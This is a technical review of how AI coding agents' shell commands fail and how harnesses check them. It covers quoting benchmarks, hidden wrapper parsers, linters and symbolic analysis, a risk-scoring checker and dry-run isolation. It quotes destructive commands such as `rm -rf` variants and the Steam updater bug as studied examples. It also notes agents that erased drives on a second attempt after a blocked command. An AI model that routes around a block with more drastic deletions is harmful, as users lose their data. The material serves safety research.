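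Running the command helps only if the test covers everywhere the command might have made a change. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, 2026) found that earlier tests monitored only a few folders. On a task to list files, `ls;rm -rf /etc` would have received a perfect score, although it deletes the system's settings. Incomplete monitoring had invalidated the scores for 18 of the 300 tasks. Jacobs and colleagues also wrote realistic wrong answers, such as a command that removes every file in a folder instead of only the text files. The automatic scoring methods they tried mistook these for correct answers more often than they did commands for unrelated tasks, so the 95% is probably too optimistic. With wider monitoring and stricter scoring, the best of 22 open models solved about 80% of the tasks.

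*BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) introduced BashBench, which has 773 single-line tasks and 179 longer scripts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a test for each task, and people reviewed every test. Each test runs the model's command in a temporary folder, with stand-ins for outside programs where necessary. Seven models, ranging from a three-billion-parameter Llama model to DeepSeek-V3.2, scored exactly 93.01% on the single-line tasks. Every model failed the same 54 tasks, and these seven passed all the others, so the functional tests don't distinguish them.

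Some of those tests may also be too lenient. The smallest Llama model passed 89.9% of them, but only 84.2% of its commands were valid Bash, so at least 44 commands passed even though Bash cannot parse them. DeepSeek-V3.2 falls to 65.3% on a stricter score that Yu and colleagues also report, which requires a clean result from the static analyzer ShellCheck.

### QuoteBench and its exact checks

QuoteBench, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, focuses on the characters that shells treat specially. Its 56 tasks fall into 14 families, such as writing text to a file, renaming files in bulk, counting matches with `grep`, making a git commit and passing a value to a program. Each family has one harmless task and three with text or file names likely to cause trouble. Li and colleagues chose the families after studying 86 incidents from their own sessions with coding agents, along with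 the public reports mentioned earlier.

The model gets an instruction and one chance to reply with a single Bash command. The command runs in a fresh folder with a 15-second limit. An automated check then examines the exact result, such as every byte of a file, the arguments a program received, or the history of a git repository. Any command that produces the right result passes. To test whether the checks were strict enough, the researchers damaged correct results in 197 ways, such as changing one byte or adding a stray file. The checks rejected all 197.

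One task asks for a file `out.txt` with exactly these two lines:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

A double-quoted `echo` fails here, as described earlier. Single quotes work if the model writes each single quote in the text as `'\''`. This command passes:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

The command also needs `'%s\n'` because `printf` treats its first argument as a template in which percent signs and backslashes have special meanings. If the model put the text itself there, `printf` would try to interpret the percent sign in `100%`.

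An exit code cannot replace such checks, since 23.4% to 47.0% of failed commands returned zero. That range, given at the start, comes from a separate part of the study in which six models gave their commands either as plain text or through a shell tool. The researchers ran all the commands with both GNU and BSD programs, with 4,368 runs for each of the four combinations.

| Form of the reply | Programs | Failed runs | Failed runs that returned zero |
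|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | GNU | 116 | 41 (35.3%) |
| Shell tool | GNU | 222 | 52 (23.4%) |
| Plain text | BSD | 138 | 48 (34.8%) |
| Shell tool | BSD | 132 | 62 (47.0%) |

Silent failures were fairly steady at about 1% of all runs. Their share of the failures varied mainly because the number of visible errors varied. An agent that trusts exit codes would have been right nearly every time in this test, but it would have missed between a quarter and a half of its mistakes. Exit codes can also suggest failure when a command worked. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be what the user wanted to know.

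### The same reply on two paths

To separate generation errors from delivery errors, which a low score alone cannot do, Li and colleagues gave each model two prompts that differ in a single sentence. In one prompt, that sentence states that Bash will run the reply directly. In the other, it states that the harness will insert the reply between the double quotes of `bash -c "..."`, which adds a second parser. Neither prompt gives advice about quoting.

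The researchers stored the replies to both prompts and ran each reply on both paths. The harness inserted the text without escaping it, as in the earlier `hello world` example. If a stored reply passes on the direct path and fails on the other, the added parser must have caused the failure, because nothing else changed.

The correct `printf` command above fails on the second path. To the outer shell, the whole command is part of a double-quoted string, in which single quotes are ordinary characters and protect nothing. It runs `date` and `pwd`, removes the double quotes around `double`, and passes the rest to the inner shell. On a computer where the working folder is `/work`, the file then contains:

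```
back\slash and Fri Jul 31 10:15:00 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /work 100%
```

The command returns zero.

The four results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such damage a comparison of two scores can hide.

| The prompt describes | Passed when run directly | Passed with the added parser |
|---|---|---|
| direct execution | 53 of 56 (94.6%) | 17 of 56 (30.4%) |
| the added parser | 31 of 56 (55.4%) | 51 of 56 (91.1%) |

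An ordinary evaluation would describe each path correctly in the prompt and compare 53 with 51. The added parser would then seem to cost only two tasks. The replay splits that difference into two parts:

```
                visible gap   =   loss in delivery   +   gain from a new reply
in tasks          51 − 53     =      (17 − 53)       +        (51 − 17)
in points          −3.6       =        −64.3         +          +60.7
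```

The 64.3-point loss consists of delivery errors, since the commands were right for the shell that the prompt described. When told about the parser, the model writes different commands and regains 60.7 points. A harness that adds a wrapper without mentioning it in the tool description would get the 30.4% result, not the 91.1%.

Models improve by adapting to the path the prompt describes, not by writing more robust commands in general. When the prompt mentions the added parser, a model might write `echo \"hello world\" > f`. The outer shell removes the backslashes, and the inner shell receives a normal quoted string. If the same command is run directly, it puts the quotation marks into the file. This is why GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 31 tasks when it wrote commands for the added parser and the researchers ran them without it.

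### Results across eight models

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on eight models at their default settings. The first three numeric columns give the number of tasks passed out of 56, and the others are in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | Same reply, added parser | New reply, parser described | Lost | Regained | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 17 | 51 | −64.3 | +60.7 | −3.6 |
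| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 16 | 50 | −71.4 | +60.7 | −10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54 | 17 | 50 | −66.1 | +58.9 | −7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 14 | 45 | −73.2 | +55.4 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54 | 16 | 33 | −67.9 | +30.4 | −37.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 15 | 32 | −64.3 | +30.4 | −33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 17 | 17 | −55.4 | 0.0 | −55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 | 11 | 8 | −58.9 | −5.4 | −64.3 |

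The six strongest models in the table passed between 91.1% and 100% of the tasks on the direct path, and GPT-5.5 passed all 56. These models rarely get quoting wrong for one Bash shell, at least when they write a single command from a clear instruction.

But even models with good direct scores did much worse when their commands went through an extra parser that they had not been told about. Every model's score fell by between 55.4 and 73.2 points, and of the 415 replies that passed directly, only 123 also passed with the extra parser. Scores fell on the 14 harmless tasks as well as on the difficult texts. The models lost between 28.6 and 57.1 points on the harmless tasks because they use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands too. For example, the extra parser breaks `rm "old plan.txt"` but not `rm 'old plan.txt'`, because the outer shell leaves the single quotes for the inner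 one. ShellCheck flagged only about a third of the commands that the parser broke, because each was well formed as the model wrote it.

As a control, the researchers escaped each reply properly before inserting it. All 448 replies then had the same outcome as on the direct path, including the 33 that had failed there. So the damage comes from the missing escaping, and a second shell is harmless if the harness escapes the text first.

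Qwen3.5-27B regained no tasks when the prompt described the parser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly worse. Each completed only one more task when the prompt also gave explicit advice on escaping. The same advice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 32 to 46 out of 56, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 gained a few tasks each, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 54 to 49. The strongest models apparently already knew how to escape a command and mainly needed to know that escaping was necessary.

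The models also follow the description closely, so a wrong description can make them fail more tasks. In another test, the prompt described a wrapper with either double or single quotes. When told the wrapper used single quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 53 tasks if the description was true but only 10 if the wrapper actually used double quotes. That was fewer than the 17 it passed through the double-quote wrapper when it expected no wrapper.

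More reasoning helped only when the prompt described the parser. Several providers let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. With the parser described, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 39.3% of tasks at its lowest effort setting and 94.6% at its highest, which used about eight times as many tokens. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each passed all 56 tasks at their best setting, although each of these scores is the best of four or five single runs. Replies written for direct execution did not become more robust with more effort. Across 26 combinations of model and effort, between 23.2% and 33.9% of these replies passed when sent through the added parser, and no model's rate moved by more than 5.4 points between settings.

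The path can also change which model seems better. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one task ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the direct path, but 18 tasks behind with the added parser, described in both prompts. Four other pairs of models also changed order, but these are weak evidence because the margins were as small as one task out of 56, or 1.8 points.

The main losses are much larger than that uncertainty. Li and colleagues collected two more sets of replies, and every model's score fell sharply in both. They also wrote 42 new difficult tasks and kept them private, so no model could have learned the answers. On those tasks, an unannounced parser lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 73.8 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 76.2.

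### Wildcards and hostile file names

Knowing about the parser helped more with some kinds of task than others. Averaged over the eight models, it recovered 50.0 points on writing JSON and 46.9 on replacing text with `sed`, but only 18.8 on handling hostile file names and 15.6 on counting matches with `grep`. On searches with `find` and a wildcard, the models did 12.5 points worse than with their original replies.

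Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how visible the danger is. An instruction to write JSON contains the quotes that need care. In a file search, the model adds the quotes itself, often out of habit. Suppose a folder contains `a.txt` and a subfolder with `b.txt`, and the model has to find all text files:

```
model writes          find . -name "*.txt"
outer shell passes    bash | -c | find . -name *.txt
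inner shell runs      find | . | -name | a.txt
```

The inner double quotes end the outer string and disappear. The inner shell then receives an unquoted wildcard and replaces it with the one matching name in the current folder. `find` searches the whole tree for files called `a.txt`, misses `b.txt` and returns zero. If the current folder held no text files, the wildcard would stay unchanged and the search would work. If it held two, `find` would report an error. So the same mistake can give a correct result, an incomplete one or an error, depending on which files are in the current folder.

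### Real ssh, tool calls and BSD programs

To check whether pasting a reply between double quotes was an artificial fault, Li and colleagues sent the stored replies through a real `ssh` command of the form `ssh localhost "..."`. The loss was the same to the decimal for seven of the eight models and differed by one task for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also sent six models' replies to the prompt that described the parser through `ssh`, and the gains matched exactly for five. The test resembles what many agents do, since a model that works on a server often writes such a command itself. But the test connected a machine to itself, so it could not show the damage that can occur when a variable or folder has different contents on two machines, as in the earlier example of the empty `$APP`.

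The JSON encoding of a tool call could also damage a command. In the separate comparison of six models, 85.7% to 98.0% of commands passed when the models used their providers' shell tools, compared with 95.4% to 99.3% when they replied in plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 10 points with the tool and the other models changed by less than four, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A correct JSON encoder by itself changed nothing. But when the researchers pasted replies into a JSON field without escaping them, six models lost 51.8 to 66.1 points, about as much as with the added shell.

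Differences between GNU and BSD programs had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues ran the main test with GNU programs on Linux and repeated it with BSD programs on macOS. For six of the eight models, no result differed by more than 3.6 points between the two systems. For the other two, the largest differences were between 7.1 and 12.5 points. The unannounced parser caused a large loss on both systems.

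An earlier set of commands, which models had written in macOS sessions, gives a more detailed picture. The researchers ran exactly the same commands again with GNU programs on Linux:

| Model | Passed on macOS | Passed on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 87.5% |
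| Claude Fable 5 | 96.4% | 91.1% |

All five models were working on a Mac, but two of them wrote commands that worked better on Linux. The other three models' commands worked better on the Mac. On Linux, the order of the top three models almost completely reversed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro moving from third to first. These figures measure how well commands written on a Mac work on Linux, not how well the models would have done if they had been writing for Linux.

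### Windows, retries and newer models

QuoteBench tests only Bash and similar shells, not PowerShell or `cmd.exe`, although the worst quoting accidents in the case reports happened on Windows. Its method also detects only some of the failures that occur there. Yang and colleagues examined 137 failures that Windows delivery paths had caused in their own benchmark, and replayed the commands from a file, as Li and colleagues had done. The replay detected all 20 failures in which Claude Code's way of starting Bash had changed the command, but none of the 48 in which PowerShell had changed the arguments while starting another program. The remaining 69 failures came from a path with both kinds of fault, and the replay detected 31 of them. In the other 38, using a file removed the first kind of fault, but the second still broke the command.

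QuoteBench also gives each model only one attempt. A real agent can read an error message, inspect the file it wrote and try again, so some of these failures would only delay it. Silent failures are more serious because nothing prompts the agent to check the result.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that would expose quoting errors and inserted a parser that always damages unescaped text, so the scores do not measure how common these problems are. A 60-point loss under those conditions is compatible with the recorded Windows sessions, in which a few percent of shell calls changed.

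Li and colleagues queried the models in July 2026, and their published results do not include successors such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Both successors have been tested on longer tasks. In *ShellBench* (2026), a set of 100 everyday tasks for agents, GPT-6 Astra scored between 62.5% and 74.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 between 61.9% and 72.8%, depending on the test condition. These scores are a poor measure of quoting because they also reflect planning, tool use and many other skills. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models queried in July, passed almost every direct QuoteBench task but only 34.4% of the 74 much harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0.

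Newer models have little room to improve when their commands are executed directly. In July, neither a stronger model nor more reasoning helped much when commands passed through a parser that the prompt didn't mention. A later model could do better by avoiding double quotes, dollar signs and backquotes wherever possible, but it has no reason to if the prompt says its commands will be executed directly.

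## Checking a command by static analysis

Static analysis examines a command without running it. A harness could analyze every command a model writes and hold back the dangerous ones. Programmers built static analysis tools for shell scripts long before agents wrote commands. These tools differ mainly in how much of the shell's behavior they reproduce. The simplest compare the text with known bad patterns. More elaborate tools work out which files a script would delete, or what kind of text one program would pass to the next.

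### Pattern rules and linters

A linter searches source code for constructions that often cause bugs. The usual linter for shell scripts is ShellCheck. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues found in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (2025) that about 65% of the top GitHub projects with over a thousand lines of shell code use ShellCheck.

ShellCheck's warning about unquoted variables is a typical rule. It flags a variable outside quotes in a position where the shell splits words. For `rm $f`, it recommends `rm "$f"`. The rule usually can't check whether the value contains a space, so a harmless command gets the same warning as a harmful one.

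An accident in 2015 showed how much such rules can miss. The script that updated the game software Steam on Linux deleted everything on the machine that the user had permission to delete. Two lines caused it, with 342 others between them:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script. `$0` holds the path by which the user started the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. The script then enters that folder and prints its full path. This works only if `$0` contains a slash:

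```
started as       /opt/steam/update.sh        update.sh
${0%/*}          /opt/steam                  update.sh
cd               succeeds                    fails (not a folder)
STEAMROOT        /opt/steam                  empty
rm receives      the contents of /opt/steam  /bin | /boot | /etc | ...
```

Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues found in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* that the 2015 version of ShellCheck gives no relevant warning about this script. ShellCheck's developers later added a rule for the pattern in the `rm` line, which recommends `${STEAMROOT:?}`, the form that stops the shell when the variable is empty. They also added a rule after an accident in 2011, when the installer for Bumblebee, a program for Nvidia graphics cards, deleted the system folder `/usr` and left computers unable to start.

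A rule about the text of one line cannot take the surrounding logic into account. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues illustrate this with two attempted repairs of the Steam script, shortened here:

```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*; fi
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" = "/" ]; then rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*; fi
```

`realpath` prints the full path of a folder. The first repair deletes files only if the folder is not the root directory, so it is safe. The second lacks the exclamation mark, so it deletes files only if the folder is the root directory. ShellCheck does not distinguish between them.

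### Simulating the Steam updater

SaSh, which Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues introduced in 2026, would distinguish such cases by what the script does. It uses symbolic execution, which steps through a program with a symbol in place of each unknown value and collects conditions that the symbols must meet.

In the Steam script, `$0` is unknown because it depends on how the user starts the script. SaSh therefore represents `${0%/*}` by a symbol. The next operator, `&&`, runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds, so SaSh copies its current state and follows both possibilities:

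```
                    if cd succeeds             if cd fails
STEAMROOT           the folder cd entered      empty
"$STEAMROOT/"*      that folder's contents     /*
effect of rm        deletes those contents     deletes everything under /
```

At the `rm` line, SaSh requires that no deleted path be critical, such as `/` or `/home`. It passes this requirement and the collected conditions to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They can't all be true if `cd` fails, so SaSh reports "Deletion of /* due to empty $STEAMROOT", with the line number.

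The full updater has 450 lines, with 83 branching points between the two lines that matter. If each had two outcomes, there could be up to 2^83 (about 10^25) routes through the script. SaSh first makes a quick pass that follows only one side of each branch, the one with more potentially destructive commands. It found the Steam bug in 4.8 seconds and did not report it for a version that checks whether `STEAMROOT` is empty before deleting.

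### Command descriptions and a model of the disk

A script contains the name `rm` but not the program's code, so SaSh needs a separate description of what `rm` does. Lazarek and colleagues wrote such descriptions by hand for a small set of commands. Each gives a condition that should hold beforehand, the effect of success and the effect of failure. In words, the description of `rm -r` is:

```
before      the path is a folder, or a file that the script has read
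success     the path is deleted
failure     nothing changes
```

SaSh applies these effects to a model of the disk instead of the disk itself. The model is a list of paths, each marked as a file, a folder or deleted, and as read or unread. The list is flat, so nothing links the entry for `src` to the entry for `src/main.c`. The model leaves out much of how a real file system works, but it keeps the solver's task manageable.

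The read mark is a rough way to detect data loss. In `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt`, the second command overwrites a file that nothing has read since the first one put it there. SaSh found this error in a command on a computing cluster that moved many files, one after another, to the same destination. It warned that the command loses data unless the destination is an existing folder. The Gemini CLI accident depended on the same condition, though it happened on Windows, which SaSh does not cover.

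SaSh assumes that a command without a description has no effect. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues propose generating these descriptions automatically. A language model would read the manual and extract the valid combinations of options. A second program would then run the command with each combination in test environments, record what happens to the files and derive the description from those records. These tests would check the model's reading of the manual against the command's actual behavior.

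SaSh deliberately simplifies how commands fail. `rm a b c` can fail on any subset of its three files, and following every combination would soon produce too many cases to analyze. SaSh therefore treats a command as either succeeding or failing completely, and it follows the failure only where the script branches on the result, as with `if` or `&&`. It also goes through most loops only three times by default.

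Lazarek and colleagues call this approach optimistic and give another reason for it. Almost any deletion is dangerous in some environment. For example, someone could start the Steam updater in a way that makes `${0%/*}` expand to `/home`. A tool that warned about every such possibility would flag most uses of `rm`, so SaSh reports only bugs that appear under favorable conditions. It can therefore miss a bug that depends on an unusual failure.

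Expansion needs a simplification too, because an unknown value could split into any number of words. SaSh keeps only the known text at the start and end of a word, and the range of how many words it might become. Consider `rm -rf $1/usr`, where `$1` is the script's first argument:

```
value of $1       /mnt/my disk
rm receives       rm | -rf | /mnt/my | disk/usr
```

SaSh can find the problem without this particular value. It records an unknown word that ends in `/usr` and may split into several words. If the value ended in a space, `/usr` would become a separate argument. According to Lazarek and colleagues, the 2001 installer for Apple's iTunes, which erased users' drives, contained code like this. SaSh finds that bug in 0.13 seconds.

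### Results on known and new bugs

The main test used 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, including those from Steam, iTunes and Bumblebee. Lazarek and colleagues turned on all of ShellCheck's optional rules and gave it credit for any related warning, even one that did not describe the bug.

| Test | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 115 of 116 | 42 of 116 |
| Rewritten versions of the 42 bugs ShellCheck found | 42 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
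| Bugs whose warning remained after the fix | 0 | 7 |

SaSh found 97 of the bugs within one second and 115 within a minute. ShellCheck found 42 bugs, 18 of them in one backup script that uses the wrong comment marks.

The rewritten scripts behave exactly like the originals but avoid the text that ShellCheck looks for. In the Steam script, moving one slash from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment was enough to avoid the warning. These tests show that the rules are brittle, but not how often people or models happen to write versions that escape them.

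The score of 115 out of 116 probably overstates somewhat how well SaSh works, because the researchers chose the eight kinds of misbehavior it looks for by reviewing the same scripts. Unreported bugs are a better test, and SaSh found 70 in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and vLLM. The researchers confirmed each one by hand, and maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. Several were unquoted paths in cleanup commands, which could delete more than intended.

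The absence of false alarms means only that SaSh stopped reporting each known bug once someone had fixed it. The researchers do not say how many warnings they rejected while searching for new bugs, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary scripts remains unknown. They also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts, but only to measure how long it took. It finished analyzing 110 of them within a minute, but had not finished three after an hour.

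The one known bug that SaSh missed was in `debootstrap`, which installs a basic Debian system into a folder. When run with an option that should only print a list of packages, the script printed the list and then deleted the folder the user had named. SaSh does not warn about this by default because many scripts intentionally delete a folder the user names, and the shell's rules do not distinguish those deletions from accidental ones.

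### Mismatches between programs in a pipeline

SaSh tracks files, but many mistakes are in the text that one program passes to another. *RT*, by Li, Lazarek and colleagues, describes a type checker for this text. In most programming languages, a type checker reports an error if a function that needs a number might receive a word. RT does something similar for shell commands by giving each one a pattern for the lines it can safely accept and another for the lines it can produce.

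Here is the beginning of a script that counts words in a collection of books:

```
find . | grep -E 'book[0-9]+\.txt' | xargs cat
```

`find` lists all files, `grep` keeps the names that match, and `xargs` passes them as arguments to `cat`, which prints the files. But `xargs` splits lines at spaces. If a file is named `my book1.txt`, `cat` receives `./my` and `book1.txt` and finds neither. ShellCheck does not warn about this script.

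RT checks whether `xargs cat` can handle every line that `grep` can produce. If it can't, RT prints a line that it can't handle. Here RT prints `./ book0.txt`, a name with a space. RT writes both sets of lines as regular expressions, the pattern notation that `grep` uses, because a computer can always decide whether one such set contains another.

The researchers tested RT on 954 programs, which took 0.02 seconds each on average. It classified 864 correctly.

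| Programs | Number | Correct verdicts | With expected formats stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bug | 224 | 161 (72%) | 210 (94%) |
| Without a bug | 730 | 703 (96%) | 716 (98%) |

A language model wrote 120 of the 224 buggy programs when the researchers asked it for common shell mistakes. The 72% figure is therefore not an estimate for the errors that agents make in real work.

In 49 of the 63 bugs that RT missed, every program in the pipeline could accept its input, but the final output was not what the author wanted. When the researchers added comments stating the expected format, RT found all 49. An agent could write such comments, since the user's request often implies the format. This would help catch mistakes in writing the command but not a misunderstanding of the request, because the model would repeat the misunderstanding in the comment.

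### From scripts to an agent's commands

Agents mostly send a line or a few lines at a time, which makes the analysis fast. The 61 scripts in SaSh's test included six short cases from reports about Claude Code, and SaSh found the bugs in all six, in at most 0.12 seconds each. One was the December 2025 command that ended in `~/`. SaSh replaces the tilde with a symbol for the home directory, which it treats as critical, so it can flag the deletion without the user's name or any information about the machine.

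Another of the six cases shows why it matters where the check runs. According to the title of the bug report, Claude Code's Bash tool treated line breaks as spaces, which caused `rm -rf` to delete unintended folders. If that is right, the text changed after the model wrote it. A check on the original text would have found separate, harmless lines, so the check would have had to run on the altered text to find the dangerous command.

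In QuoteBench, Li and colleagues report that ShellCheck flagged only 34.6% of the commands that the unannounced extra parser broke, compared with 11.4% of those that survived, so a warning was at least a sign of fragility. A check can account for an added parser only if it analyzes the complete text after the last wrapper or includes an accurate description of every parser that follows.

The Windows accidents would require the second approach. The command that erased a C: drive in June 2026 was valid PowerShell, and its target became a lone backslash only as it was passed to `cmd.exe`. SaSh and RT analyze Unix shell commands, so they would not help here. PowerShell linters such as PSScriptAnalyzer look for suspicious patterns in the PowerShell text, but this error lies in how a different shell interprets that text.

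A short command also leaves out information that a script would contain. In the Steam updater, the assignment to `STEAMROOT` is in the same file as the deletion, but an agent may set `DIR` in one tool call and run `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` in another. An analyzer that receives only the second call has no value for `DIR`. It can warn every time, which soon becomes tiresome, or assume the variable is set and miss the dangerous case where it isn't.

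A harness has an advantage over a linter here because it runs on the machine where the command will run. It can check whether `DIR` is empty in the current shell session, but it must track whether that session stays open, because a new shell may have different values. It can also list the folder before an `rm *` and find a stray file named `-r`. SaSh would miss that file because it never reads the disk and treats every unknown argument as a file name rather than an option.

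RT already has a mode that reads current files and variables. In the full version of the book script, `tr`, a program that replaces characters, converts all words to capitals, and a later step looks them up in a dictionary. If the dictionary contains only lowercase words, nothing can match, and RT finds this error only if it reads the dictionary. Such cases were rare in the test. Without annotations, turning the mode off changed the number of correct verdicts by one. Even with the mode on, RT cannot determine some values in advance, because the output of a command inside `$(...)` is unknown until that command runs, and a file can change between the check and the execution.

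Static analysis cannot determine what the user wanted, even with complete information about the machine. An agent that has picked the wrong folder can still write a correct command to delete it. A list of critical paths would protect the home directory, and perhaps would have stopped the deletion of a Windows profile in August 2026. But an ordinary project folder would not be on such a list, and an agent that could never delete one would be of little use for cleaning up.

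### Scoring commands and the cost of false alarms

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, designed a checker specifically for agents' Bash commands. CARE, published in July, parses a command and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. The first reflects the type of command, so deleting files counts as riskier than listing them. The second reflects the paths, and writing to a system folder scores higher than reading from it. The third depends on whether the command matches any of 139 known dangerous patterns, and the fourth on its structure, for instance whether it passes text to another program for execution. CARE then combines them:

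```
score = 0.3 × type + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command with a score below 0.15 and blocks one with a score of 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one kind of evidence is strong enough on its own, such as a write to a protected path. Otherwise, it sends the command and the scores to a language model, which decides. For example, a command with a type score of 0.6 and no other evidence gets an overall score of 0.18, so it goes to the model.

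The main test had 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. CARE sent only 23 of the 549 to the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, so the average delay stayed low. The table compares CARE with the same model judging every command and with Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM.

| Method | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |
| CARE without the language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.3 ms |
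| Qwen3-Coder-30B judging every command | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |

The language model helped only slightly. It cleared three more safe commands, all of which copied files between machines, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The 75.9% cannot be applied to accidents, because the dangerous commands came mostly from collections of attacks. Accidental mistakes often look much more ordinary. For example, `rm -r build output` contains no suspicious pattern and is only missing a pair of quotes. CARE also judges each command separately, without the user's request or the conversation, so it has nothing to compare the command with.

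The false-alarm rate of 0.9% is a better guide to ordinary use, since the safe commands were everyday ones. But the rate depends on what the agent is doing. In further tests, Liu and colleagues drew safe commands from a pool in which nearly a third looked alarming but were harmless, such as one that deletes temporary files from `/tmp`. CARE blocked between 8.1% and 13.0% of the safe commands in these tests. An agent that cleans up folders would probably have a false-alarm rate closer to this range than to 0.9%.

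Even if CARE blocks only 0.9% of safe commands, most of its blocks can be mistakes when dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76 of them and also block about 90 safe ones. If only 10 were dangerous, the same rates would give about 8 correct blocks and 91 wrong ones. A stricter setting blocks more safe commands. With the lower threshold at 0.10 instead of 0.15, and without the language model, CARE stopped 96.8% of the dangerous commands in the main test but also 23.1% of the safe ones.

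Wrongly blocking a command wastes an agent's time and can keep it from finishing its task. Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 harmless tasks with up to five turns each. It solved 65.3% without any checker and the same share with CARE, which blocked four commands. With Granite Guardian, which blocked commands 529 times, it solved 49.3%. Blocking may also add risk, because an agent that cannot run one command usually tries another. In several of the Cursor accidents, the agent erased the drive on a second attempt, after a less drastic command had failed. A checker that returns a safer form of the command, as ShellCheck does when it recommends `${STEAMROOT:?}`, gives the agent less reason to try something else.

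## Dry runs and reversible execution

A dry run gets a command's effects from the machine itself, while static analysis predicts them from the command's text. The dry run either lets the shell expand the command and stops there, or runs the whole command and keeps the changes from becoming permanent. Either way, it uses the current variables and files, which a static analyzer often doesn't have.

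### Previews with echo and built-in options

The simplest way to preview a command is to put `echo` in front of it. The shell expands the line as usual, and `echo` prints the arguments instead of acting on them, so `echo rm *.log` shows every file the wildcard matched. In PowerShell, `echo` prints each argument on its own line. For the command that erased a C: drive in June 2026, one of those lines would have been `rmdir /s /q \`.

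In Bash, `echo` joins its arguments with spaces, which hides word splitting. If `f` holds `my notes.txt`, `echo rm $f` and `echo rm "$f"` print the same text, although `rm $f` would try to delete two files, `my` and `notes.txt`, and `rm "$f"` would try to delete only `my notes.txt`. `printf '<%s>\n' rm $f` shows the difference because it prints each argument in its own brackets.

A more serious problem is that `echo` replaces only one program, and the shell still carries out the rest of the line.

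| Attempted preview | What happens |
|---|---|
| `echo sort names.txt > names.txt` | the shell empties `names.txt`, and `echo` writes the words `sort names.txt` into it |
| `echo rm $(./find-old.sh)` | the shell runs the script `find-old.sh` |
| `echo cd build && rm -rf *` | `echo` succeeds, so `rm` clears out the current folder |

The last preview does more harm than the command it was meant to check, which would have deleted only the contents of `build`. Even a harmless `echo` doesn't show how the program will treat its arguments. For example, `echo mv a.py archive` prints the same line whether or not the folder `archive` exists.

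Some programs can simulate their own work. `rsync -nv` lists the files it would copy (with `-n` alone, it prints no list), `git clean -n` lists the files it would delete, and PowerShell's `Remove-Item -WhatIf` names the items it would remove. But `rm` has no such option, and the spelling varies between programs. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, list `--dry-run`, `--simulate`, `--just-print` and several others. The short form `-n` is especially risky to guess at:

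| Command | Effect of `-n` |
|---|---|
| `git clean -n` | lists files without deleting them |
| `git commit -n` | makes the commit and skips some of the project's automatic checks |
| `cp -n a.txt b.txt` | copies the file unless `b.txt` exists |
| `sed -n -i 's/old/new/' f.txt` (GNU) | leaves `f.txt` empty |

`-WhatIf` has a similar problem, because only PowerShell's own commands support it. `cmd /c rmdir /s /q old -WhatIf` deletes `old` and then tries to delete a folder called `-WhatIf`.

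A built-in dry run also takes a different code path from the real operation, so the two can disagree. Lamprou and colleagues found, for example, that `rsync`'s dry run leaves some effects out of the log file requested with `--log-file`.

### Running a command on a private layer

`try`, which Lamprou and colleagues presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2026, does a dry run of any Linux command by executing it on a private view of the disk.

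1. Preparation. `try` creates an empty folder, called the upper layer, and uses a part of the Linux kernel called OverlayFS to lay it over the real file system. It does this in a namespace, which gives a group of processes its own view of the system and lets `try` work without administrator rights.
2. Execution. The command runs with its usual paths. When it opens a file, the kernel looks in the upper layer first and then in the real file system. Everything the command writes goes into the upper layer. When it deletes a file, the kernel puts a marker there that hides the original.
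3. Review. `try` lists the changes in the upper layer and asks whether to apply them.
4. Conclusion. If the user accepts, `try` moves the new files to their real locations and deletes the originals that have markers. If the user declines, the real files stay as they were.

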